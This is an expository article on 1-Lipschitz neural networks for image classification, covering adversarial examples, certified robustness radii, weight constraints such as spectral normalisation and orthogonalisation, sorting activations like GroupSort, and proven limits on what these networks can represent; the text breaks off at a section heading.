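# 1-Lipschitz neural networks: certified robustness, interpretable gradients and their cost

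## From adversarial examples to a guarantee: what a Lipschitz bound says

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is built so that its output never changes by more than its input does. If the input moves by 0.1, in any direction and from any starting point, the output moves by at most 0.1. Ordinary networks lack this property, and an invisible change to a picture can completely change their output. Researchers build 1-Lipschitz networks mainly for image classification, where a single run on a picture gives a distance within which provably no alteration can change the predicted class. Some of these networks are also most sensitive to pixels that form recognisable patterns, which interests people who want to explain a classifier's decisions. The constraint reduces accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is avoidable.

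An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and outputs a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the top score minus the runner-up's. The margin alone doesn't measure how safe the prediction is.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a trained network assign it a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping the pixel values in their valid range. They posed this as an optimisation problem and, because an exact solution is out of reach, approximated one with a standard numerical optimiser. The method worked for every network they studied and on every sample. Their best-known examples use AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the photograph collection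 ImageNet. Each altered photograph looks the same as its original, but AlexNet labels all of them "ostrich".

They called such inputs *adversarial examples*. Adversarial changes do far more damage than random noise of the same size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples for the first and enlarged the changes somewhat. The second network misclassified 43% of these enlarged examples, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Biggio and others had independently found the same weakness while studying how attackers evade classifiers, as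 Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the whole subject.

Many defences followed, and better attacks broke a good number of them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) describes a case in which other researchers showed that many of the defences accepted at a leading conference gave inadequate protection, soon after the acceptances were announced. Surviving known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones. This is why researchers are interested in a proof that covers every possible change to the input up to some size.

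### How far a network can stretch a distance

"Size" needs a definition. The *Euclidean norm* of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares,

$$\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2},$$

and the distance between two pictures is the norm of their difference. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two common test distances are 36/255 (about 0.141) and 72/255 (about 0.282). These are small. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, consist of 3,072 numbers each. A change of norm 36/255 could move one of those numbers by 36 of its 255 brightness levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level.

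The *Lipschitz constant* of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x - y\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $f$ outputs a single number, the constant is also its steepest slope, meaning the greatest length of its gradient.

The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is easy to find. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector, which cancels in the difference between two outputs. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. This factor is the *spectral norm* of $W$, written $\|W\|_2$, and it equals the largest singular value of $W$ (the singular values are the matrix's stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions). The usual activation function, ReLU,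 replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

Constants multiply through layers. If the first layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the second by at most $L_2$, then

$$\|f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(y))\|_2 \le L_2\,\|f_1(x) - f_1(y)\|_2 \le L_2 L_1\,\|x - y\|_2,$$

and likewise for any number of layers.

Szegedy and colleagues applied this to AlexNet. Its five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. None of these is very large, but they multiply to about 790,000, even leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. The bound therefore allows a change of norm 0.001 at the input to become a change of norm 790 at the output. This is consistent with the existence of adversarial examples but doesn't prove it, as the researchers stressed, because a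 network with a large upper bound can still be stable. The bound is conclusive only when it is small, in which case it rules adversarial examples out. The researchers suggested penalising the layers' bounds in training, and much of the later work grew from that suggestion.

### Why multiplying the layers overshoots

Two small matrices show how far off the product can be. Let the first layer double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let the next layer do the reverse:

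$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product rule gives a bound of 4. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the rule multiplies the worst cases of the two layers, while here the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches.

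Something similar happens in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that the product is exact only if the activation functions carry the most-stretched direction coming out of each layer onto the most-stretched direction going into the next, which they generally don't. In an idealised case, where these directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction, the product overshoots by a factor of about π at every activation layer, or nearly 100 in total for five linear layers. They also trained small networks on inputs with only two coordinates, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. The product was 33 against a grid-search value of 6.6 with four layers, and 19,248 against 17 with ten. Their refinement, which treats layers in neighbouring pairs, lowered the ten-layer figure to about 2,463, still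 more than a hundred times too high.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant, rather than a bound on it, is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all such networks unless P = NP. Approximating the constant can also be hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) studied the constants for two other measures of distance, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. They showed that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate even within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description.

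*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) mostly rules out the hope that the difficulty comes only from the huge number of input dimensions. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the naive method checks every piece and takes the steepest slope. The number of pieces grows very quickly with the input dimension. The paper proves, under the same conjecture, that no method does essentially better in general, because the dimension has to appear in the exponent of the running time. For networks of three or more layers, this holds even for approximating the Lipschitz constant.

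All of this concerns the worst case, so a particular network's Lipschitz constant may still be easy to measure. But it makes training a network without constraints and measuring its constant afterwards an unpromising plan. The alternative is to build the network so that the product of its layers' constants is small from the start. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is also at most 1, so the bound doesn't need to be estimated.

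### From a margin to a certified radius

Take two classes first, with a single score $f$ whose sign decides between them. A perturbation $\delta$ can change the prediction only by taking the score to zero, and so must move it by at least $|f(x)|$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, then $\delta$ moves the score by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{L}$$

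can therefore change the class. This distance is a *certified radius*. For a 1-Lipschitz score it is simply $|f(x)|$, and the input lies at least that far from the decision boundary. It may lie further away, since the score can climb more slowly than the constraint allows.

With several classes the network puts out a vector of scores $F(x)$, and the predicted class $c$ loses its place when some rival $j$ catches up. An attacker gains by lowering $F_c$ and by raising $F_j$, but both movements draw on one budget, because the whole output vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The best split is an equal one. Each score then moves by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ and the gap between them closes by $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. (Algebraically, the gap is the product of $F$ with a vector that has 1 in place $c$, −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the length of that vector is $\sqrt{2}$.) The prediction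 stands as long as the gap stays positive, so

$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the formula in this form. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to the Euclidean norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the version for a general $p$-norm, where the factor is $2^{1-1/p}$, which becomes 2 if we measure a change by its largest entry.

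A year earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had given the first guarantee for individual inputs. Their argument follows the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The change in the gap $F_c - F_j$ along that line is the sum of its slopes, so it cannot exceed the length of the line times the steepest slope nearby. For the Euclidean norm, the prediction holds for every $\delta$ with

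$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{\max_{y\in B(x,R)}\|\nabla F_c(y)-\nabla F_j(y)\|_2},\; R\right\},$$

where $B(x,R)$ is the ball of radius $R$ around the input. The cap at $R$ is there because the slopes outside the ball are unknown. A larger ball leaves room for a larger guarantee but may take in steeper ground, so one picks the best $R$. For a linear classifier, whose slope is the same everywhere, the result is the exact distance to the boundary.

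This certificate uses the slope near one input (a *local* constant), while the margin formula uses a bound for the whole input space (a *global* one). Hein and Andriushchenko preferred the local constant because, they argued, an ideal classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes abruptly between them. A global constant reflects only the abrupt transitions, so it gives needlessly small certificates in the flat regions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones computed layer by layer. However, they worked out their bound for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and the computation it requires grows quickly with depth. A global bound is computed once per network, after which each input needs one forward pass.

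That factor of 8 combines the slack from using a global constant instead of a local one with the slack from using a product bound instead of the true constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the two separately on a small convolutional network, estimating the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. With ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the estimated global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one, so nearly all the slack came from multiplying the layers' bounds. When they trained the same network for a large margin relative to the bound, the factor of 40 fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. That radius is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 that an attack needed against the ordinarily trained network. These results come from one small network, but they suggest that the product bound is too loose to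 be useful mainly when the network is trained without taking it into account.

Suppose a network has $L = 1$ and its margin on some picture is 0.3. The certified radius is $0.3/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.212$, so the picture is certified at distance $36/255 \approx 0.141$ but not at $72/255 \approx 0.282$, which would take a margin of about 0.4. If the best available bound on the same network's constant were 4, as with the two matrices above, the certified radius would shrink to 0.053 and the picture would fail at both distances, although the network's behaviour would be unchanged.

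Margins from different networks can't be compared without their Lipschitz constants. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, so the certified radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues give an example with one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used 56-layer design, classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but moving the picture about 0.07 in the direction of steepest descent reduces that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture, which by the formula means a margin of only about 0.34. The ordinary network actually fails at 0.07, and could fail closer in some other direction, while the 1-Lipschitz network provably keeps the same class within 0.24 in every direction.

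### Robust, certifiable, and the other defences

Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A classifier is *robust* at an input if no perturbation up to a given size changes its prediction. It is *certifiable* if some computation on the model can establish this. Neither property implies the other. A network trained on heavily distorted pictures may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny.

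The usual measure is *certified robust accuracy* (CRA). At a distance $\varepsilon$, it is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $\varepsilon$. For example, a network might label 80 of 100 test images correctly, with a certified radius of at least 36/255 for 60 of those 80 and at least 72/255 for 35. Its *clean accuracy*, measured on unperturbed images, is then 80%, and its CRA is 60% at 36/255 and 35% at 72/255. If the computed certificate is sound, CRA is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. It can be too low because a loose certificate may miss inputs that are in fact safe.

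Lipschitz constraints have three main alternatives. *Adversarial training* attacks the network during training and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. It often makes networks much harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee because the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate. *Formal verification* encodes a trained network and the permitted perturbations as constraints, then uses a solver to search for a violation. Solving this problem exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so practical verifiers often solve relaxed versions that may return "unknown". *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any underlying classifier and certifies a radius that grows with the size of the majority, but the certificate holds only with high probability, and every prediction requires many runs of the network.

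For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so computing it takes one forward pass and no solver or vote. The hard part is training, because the network has to learn large margins under the Lipschitz constraint. If the margins are small, the certificates are still valid, but their radii are so small that they are almost useless.

### Input gradients and saliency maps

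The slopes that limit a certificate also have a use in explanation. The *input gradient* of a class score is the list of its slopes with respect to each pixel value, that is, how fast the score would change if one nudged that value alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, where the score is $w \cdot x + b$ and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from linear. Close to a particular picture $x_0$, though, a linear function approximates it,

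$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0},$$

and $w$, the input gradient, takes the place of the weights. One backward pass through the network computes it.

Their *saliency map* shows the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel; for colour pictures, they take the largest of the three colour values. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the class score most. The maps also carry information about where objects are. The researchers combined them with a colour-based segmentation method to draw boxes around objects, using a network trained only on labels. In a 2013 competition this gave an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on locations. The result is partly due to the segmentation step, because the raw maps may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

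A saliency map is thus also a rough guide for an attacker, since it marks the pixels where a small change affects the score most. In an ordinary network, the gradient behind the map can be very long, while the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz score has length at most 1 wherever it exists. This limit on the total length doesn't determine how the sensitivity is spread over the pixels, so the constraint alone does not make a saliency map resemble anything in the picture.

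## 2017 to 2019: the first constrained networks, and what they could not represent

Researchers first tried to build 1-Lipschitz networks by limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They left the ReLU activation function unchanged because it is already 1-Lipschitz. The resulting networks gave weak certificates even on the training data, partly because of ReLU.

### Two ways to control the weight matrices

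In 2017 Cisse and colleagues introduced *Parseval networks*. They wanted the columns of every weight matrix $W$ to have length 1 and to stand at right angles to one another, because such a matrix preserves the length of every vector. In symbols the condition is $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Training adds a penalty for departures from it, proportional to

$$\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

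the sum of the squared entries of the difference. After each ordinary training step, a second step reduces this penalty:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\, W W^\top W.$$

This second step changes each singular value $\sigma$ of $W$ to $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$, so values below 1 rise and values slightly above 1 fall. With $\beta = 0.5$, repeating the step takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues note that, with this $\beta$, the step is exactly one round of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

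*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) points out that in practice people train Parseval networks with a much smaller $\beta$, for example 0.0003. The same singular value would then need more than 12,000 steps to reach 0.999, while ordinary training steps keep disturbing the matrix. If training stops early, the matrix may still be far from orthonormal. A Parseval network is therefore only roughly 1-Lipschitz, and a certificate that assumes $L = 1$ could be wrong.

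Miyato and colleagues proposed *spectral normalisation* in 2018, for networks that learn to generate images. It divides each matrix by its largest singular value, so the network uses $W/\|W\|_2$ in place of $W$. A method called power iteration estimates that singular value cheaply. It starts from a random vector and multiplies alternately by $W^\top$ and $W$, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. Every round favours the direction that $W$ stretches most, until the vector settles on it and the amount of stretching gives the norm. (The estimate approaches the true norm from below, which matters for the soundness of certificates.)

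Spectral normalisation sets only the largest singular value to 1 and scales the others in proportion, so singular values of 2, 1 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The constraint would allow all three to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in practice. A signal that is halved in each of ten layers shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. The bound of 1 still holds, but the network's actual slope may be far below it, and its margins will be correspondingly small.

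### Good classifiers exist, but training did not find them

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) showed how large the certified radii could be for a fixed set of labelled pictures. If any two pictures with different labels lie more than $c$ apart, a 1-Lipschitz score can classify every picture in the set correctly with a certified radius of $c/2$. The score has a cone-shaped hill of height $c/2$ and slope 1 over each picture of the first class, and an equally deep pit of the same shape under each picture of the second. No hill overlaps a pit, so the score is 1-Lipschitz.

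In MNIST, 95% of the digits lie at least 4.06 from the nearest digit of another class, which allows a radius of about 2.03. The corresponding distance in CIFAR-10 is 4.58, which allows a radius of about 2.29. Both radii are many times the usual test distance of 0.141. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that a score made of hills and pits memorises its examples and would probably do badly on new pictures. It still shows that the constraint does not prevent a score from fitting the training data.

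Networks fell far short of this. Huster and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layers' norms. Increasing the penalty at first enlarged the certified region but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Beyond a certain point, increasing it lowered accuracy further without improving the certificates. Extra layers helped only slightly under the Euclidean norm. Under the maximum norm, which measures a change by its largest entry, the deeper networks were hard to train at all.

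The certificates were about as poor on the training digits as on new ones. This indicates *underfitting*, meaning that the networks fit even their training examples poorly. Underfitting can occur because the training method fails to find a good network, or because the family of networks doesn't contain one. Huster and colleagues proved that these networks had the second problem.

### The absolute value with ReLU

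Their example is the function $|x|$, which is 1-Lipschitz and has a single corner. Two ReLU units are enough to build it:

$$|x| = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} x\right).$$

Each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the layerwise bound is 2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is loose because it includes the case where both units are active at once, which never happens, since one is active only for positive $x$ and the other only for negative $x$.

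No other choice of weights for a single hidden layer gives a smaller bound. For large positive inputs, the slope of 1 has to come from units with positive input weights, and for large negative inputs, the slope of −1 has to come from units with negative input weights. The absolute values of the products of each unit's input and output weights therefore sum to at least 2, and the product of the two layers' norms can't be smaller than that sum. Bringing the bound down to 1 requires halving the function, which also halves the certified radius at every point.

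For the maximum norm, Huster and colleagues proved a limit that holds at any depth. They add up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends. Applying a ReLU can't increase this total, and a network with layerwise bound $k$ has a total of at most $2k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes have size 1 each, so the total is 4 and $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with nine corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 20, so it needs a bound of at least 10, although its Lipschitz constant is 1.

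Bounding two neighbouring layers jointly gives the correct bound for $|x|$, but Huster and colleagues found another simple 1-Lipschitz function for which even the joint bound is 2. They also remarked that their limit carries over to the Euclidean norm because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum norm. This premise is false in general. For example, the column $(1, 1)$ has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$ and maximum norm 1, so the Euclidean case needed a separate argument.

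### Why ReLU networks lose slope

Anil and colleagues studied networks with one output whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1, and whose activation functions, like ReLU, are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease and act on one number at a time. They proved that if the gradient of such a network $f$ has length 1 at almost every input, then $f$ is linear (up to an added constant).

The proof starts from the chain rule, which gives the gradient as a product,

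$$\nabla f(x)^\top = W_L\, D_{L-1}\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1\, W_1,$$

where each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation functions in layer $l$, all between 0 and 1. None of these factors can lengthen a vector. If the product has length 1, none of them may have shortened it either.

The last matrix $W_L$ is a single row $w$, because there is one output. Both $w$ and $wD_{L-1}$ must have length 1. Subtracting the square of one length from the square of the other gives

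$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(1 - d_i^2) = 0.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero, and each unit $i$ has either $w_i = 0$ or $d_i = 1$. A unit with $w_i = 0$ has no effect on the output, and a unit whose slope is 1 almost everywhere only adds a constant to its input. The last layer of activation functions therefore adds no nonlinearity, so the matrices on either side of it merge into one. Repeating this argument for each layer down to the input leaves a single linear map.

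A ReLU unit has slope 1 when its input is positive and blocks the gradient otherwise. If its input is always positive, the unit passes the whole gradient but adds no nonlinearity, so it can make the network nonlinear only by blocking the gradient on some inputs.

This theorem rules out representing $|x|$ exactly, but it sets no minimum on the error of an approximation. It applies only to functions with slope 1 almost everywhere, and later researchers argued that a classifier never needs such a function. But some useful functions do have this property, such as the signed distance function. Its absolute value at each input equals the distance to the decision boundary, so it gives the largest possible certificate.

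The loss also appears in networks that do not need a slope of 1. Anil and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with orthonormal weights, scaled to limit the Lipschitz constant to at most 10. The steepest slopes they observed in the ReLU network were nearer 8. They also found that, without a constraint, hardly any unit was active for more than 40% of the digits. Tightening the constraint kept more units active, and in the worst case about 10% of them were active for every digit and so did no nonlinear processing.

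### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two it is called MinMax, or MaxMin in many papers. Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed this pairwise version in 2016. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so at almost every input GroupSort acts as a permutation, which preserves the length of any gradient that passes back through it. The theorem doesn't apply to GroupSort because each output depends on more than one input.

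MinMax represents the absolute value exactly, with a bound of 1:

$$|x| = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \end{pmatrix}\,\mathrm{MinMax}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \end{pmatrix} x\right),$$

with the larger number placed first. For $x = -3$, the first matrix gives about −2.12 and 2.12. Sorting swaps them, and the last matrix computes $2.12/\sqrt2 + 2.12/\sqrt2 = 3$. Both matrices have spectral norm 1.

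MinMax folds space. For a pair $(x, y)$, it preserves the sum $x + y$ and replaces the difference $x - y$ with its absolute value, so the half of the plane where $y$ is larger lands on top of the other half. This fold never increases the distance between two points. An orthogonal matrix applied before the fold turns the space, which allows the network to fold along any flat surface. Several folds in succession turn a complicated surface into one that a linear map can represent.

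The weight matrices have to preserve length as well. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced by a matrix whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. This is the argument for orthogonal layers, which other researchers soon extended to convolutions. Anil and colleagues ran the Björck algorithm inside the network, with two or three iterations at each forward pass and 15 or more at the end of training, so that the final matrices are nearly orthonormal.

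To measure what difference this makes, they needed a task with a known best answer, so they used the *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions. This is the least average distance one has to move the first distribution to turn it into the second. It equals the largest possible gap between a 1-Lipschitz function's average values on the two distributions. If one distribution is a single point and the other a sphere of radius 1 around it, the distance is 1 and the best function is a cone of slope 1. A trained network's gap then shows how close it came to the cone.

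| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks reached about half of the possible value, and adding depth helped little. MinMax networks did much better, but their results also worsened as the number of inputs grew.

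The choice of weight constraint mattered about as much as the activation function when Anil and colleagues estimated the Wasserstein distance between MNIST and the output of a digit generator. Every 1-Lipschitz network underestimates this distance, so higher estimates are better. Switching from spectral normalisation to orthonormal weights raised the estimate from 0.95 to 1.40 for ReLU and from 1.36 to 2.16 for MinMax.

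The differences were smaller on MNIST classification. With orthonormal weights and a tuned Lipschitz constant, the test error was 1.54% for ReLU, 1.25% for MinMax, and 2.06% for sorting the whole layer, which had clearly been the best on the cones. Networks that sort pairs can represent the same functions as networks that sort whole layers, because enough rounds of swapping pairs will sort any list, but sorting whole layers is often harder to train. *Sandwich Slice* (2026) compared three kinds of 1-Lipschitz function, and its results agree with the cone experiments. The GroupSort network was the only one that both used nearly all of the permitted slope (0.995) and reproduced the target's shape. It fell short only in a thin strip where the target's gradient jumps.

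### What sorting networks can approximate

A family of networks is *dense* in the 1-Lipschitz functions if it can approximate every such function as closely as desired. Experiments on a few shapes can't show this, but Anil and colleagues proved it for some GroupSort networks by adapting the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions.

Their version concerns a set $\mathcal{A}$ of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region. The set must satisfy two conditions:

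- If $f$ and $g$ belong to $\mathcal{A}$, so do their pointwise maximum and minimum.
- For any two points $x \neq y$ and any two values with $|a - b| \le \|x - y\|$, some function in $\mathcal{A}$ has the value $a$ at $x$ and $b$ at $y$.

Then for every 1-Lipschitz function $g$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon$, some member of $\mathcal{A}$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ over the whole region.

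To see why, we fix a point $x$. For each other point $y$, we choose a function in $\mathcal{A}$ that agrees with $g$ at both $x$ and $y$, so it lies below $g + \varepsilon$ near $y$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the minimum of the corresponding functions lies below $g + \varepsilon$ everywhere and still agrees with $g$ at $x$. Repeating this for every $x$ gives a collection of minimum functions, each of which lies above $g - \varepsilon$ near its own $x$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods again cover the region, so the maximum of the corresponding minimum functions is within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere.

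A network with a single linear layer can meet the second condition. To meet the first, we can stack the weight matrices of two networks so that they run side by side, then apply MinMax to their two outputs. MinMax puts the maximum in one position and the minimum in the other, and the last layer selects whichever is required.

The stacking works only for certain norms. In the Euclidean version of the theorem, each row of the first weight matrix has length at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. Stacking adds rows without changing the old ones, so the limits still hold. Under a spectral-norm limit the construction fails, because two matrices of norm 1 can form a stack of norm $\sqrt{2}$. Anil and colleagues left that case open, though they had found no 1-Lipschitz function that GroupSort networks with a spectral-norm limit failed to approximate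 in practice. A later analysis, *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), also measures the weights by their rows. Most networks trained for Euclidean certificates have a spectral-norm limit, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, showed that the difficulty comes entirely from limiting each layer separately. Under mild conditions on the activation function, networks with one hidden layer that are $L$-Lipschitz as a whole are dense in the $L$-Lipschitz functions. For example, the two-unit ReLU network for $|x|$ has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever its layers' norms. This is little help in practice because the true constant is hard to compute, and layerwise limits are popular because they are easy to check.

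### A zigzag that MinMax cannot draw

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a function of one variable that MinMax networks with spectral-norm limits can't represent. It rises with slope 1 up to $x = -\tfrac12$, falls with slope −1 until $x = \tfrac12$, then rises again with slope 1, so its graph looks like the letter N.

Their proof uses the folding picture. A MinMax network that isn't linear must make a first fold somewhere, say at the input $x_0$. Take two inputs at equal distances on either side of $x_0$, a distance $\delta$ apart. Before the fold, their images differed by $\theta\delta$ in the folded coordinate, for some fixed $\theta \neq 0$. After it they agree in that coordinate. No later layer can restore the lost distance, so

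$$|f(x_0 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}) - f(x_0 - \tfrac{\delta}{2})| \le \sqrt{1-\theta^2}\;\delta \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

Over a long interval around $x_0$, however, the N-shaped function climbs by $\delta - 2$, and the ratio $(\delta - 2)/\delta$ approaches 1 as $\delta$ grows. With $\theta = 0.1$, the contradiction appears once $\delta$ exceeds about 400.

The argument therefore depends on unbounded inputs, while pixel values are bounded. For the interval from −3 to 3, the evidence is experimental. Prach and Lampert trained networks with three layers of width 40 on 1,000 points of the function, and after 1,000 passes through the data the MinMax network's curve still visibly differed from it. This doesn't contradict the density theorem of Anil and colleagues, which concerns bounded regions and a different limit on the weights.

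Prach and Lampert then made the N shape into an activation function with two adjustable corners. They proved that networks using it can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that consists of finitely many straight pieces. If the function has $k$ corners, a network of width 2 with $k + 5$ linear layers can represent it. Other researchers had already shown that networks using adjustable activation functions with three straight pieces can represent all these functions, but found them hard to train.

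The extra expressive power made little difference to classification. Prach and Lampert compared the two activation functions in nine settings, combining three image datasets with three kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer. At a distance of 36/255, the new function gave a higher CRA in seven of them, but the largest gain was 0.9 percentage points, so the inability to represent an N-shaped function seems to be a small part of what limits these classifiers. The initial values of the corners mattered far more. One kind of network reached a CRA of 60.7% on CIFAR-10 when the new function was initialized to imitate MinMax, but only 51.2% when it was initialized as the identity.

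### Harder limits in the maximum norm

Elementwise activation functions fail much more badly in the maximum norm, the natural measure when an attacker may change every pixel a little. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied inputs made of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in the maximum norm, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify a radius of $\tfrac12$ for all of them, whatever their labels. But they proved that for each rule that depends only on the number of ones, such as logical AND, OR or a majority vote, there is a set of inputs on which no network with elementwise activation functions and layerwise limits can certify a radius of more than $1/(2d)$. For $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, that is about 0.0006.

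The OR function shows why. A classifier for OR has to separate the all-zeros input from the $d$ inputs that contain a single one. Under the maximum norm, the absolute weights going into a unit add up to at most 1. The absolute changes in a first-layer unit, summed over the $d$ ways of switching one coordinate from 0 to 1, therefore also add up to at most 1. An elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation function can't increase this total, and neither can the next layer, because its absolute weights into each unit also add up to at most 1. The same bound therefore holds for each output at any depth, so a switch changes an output by at most $1/d$ on average. The function $\max(x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is also 1-Lipschitz, but each switch changes it by 1.

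Zhang and colleagues showed that when an elementwise network approximates the maximum of $d$ entries between 0 and 1, or the $k$-th largest entry for any $k$, its error is at least $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$ on some input. Always outputting $\tfrac12$ gives a maximum error of $\tfrac12$, so for large $d$ even the best elementwise network is hardly better.

Huster's limit covered ReLU, but this one covers every elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation function, including the N-shaped one. Sorting avoids this limit, but a MinMax layer compares numbers only in pairs, and for some of these rules the number of layers has to grow in proportion to $d$. Another design needs only two layers. Each of its units measures the maximum-norm distance between its input and a learned vector, which already involves a maximum over all coordinates. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a good network for this norm needs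 operations that pick entries by rank, and designed SortNet, which combines sorting and distance units. SortNet had better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on several image datasets.

### ReLU with a skip connection

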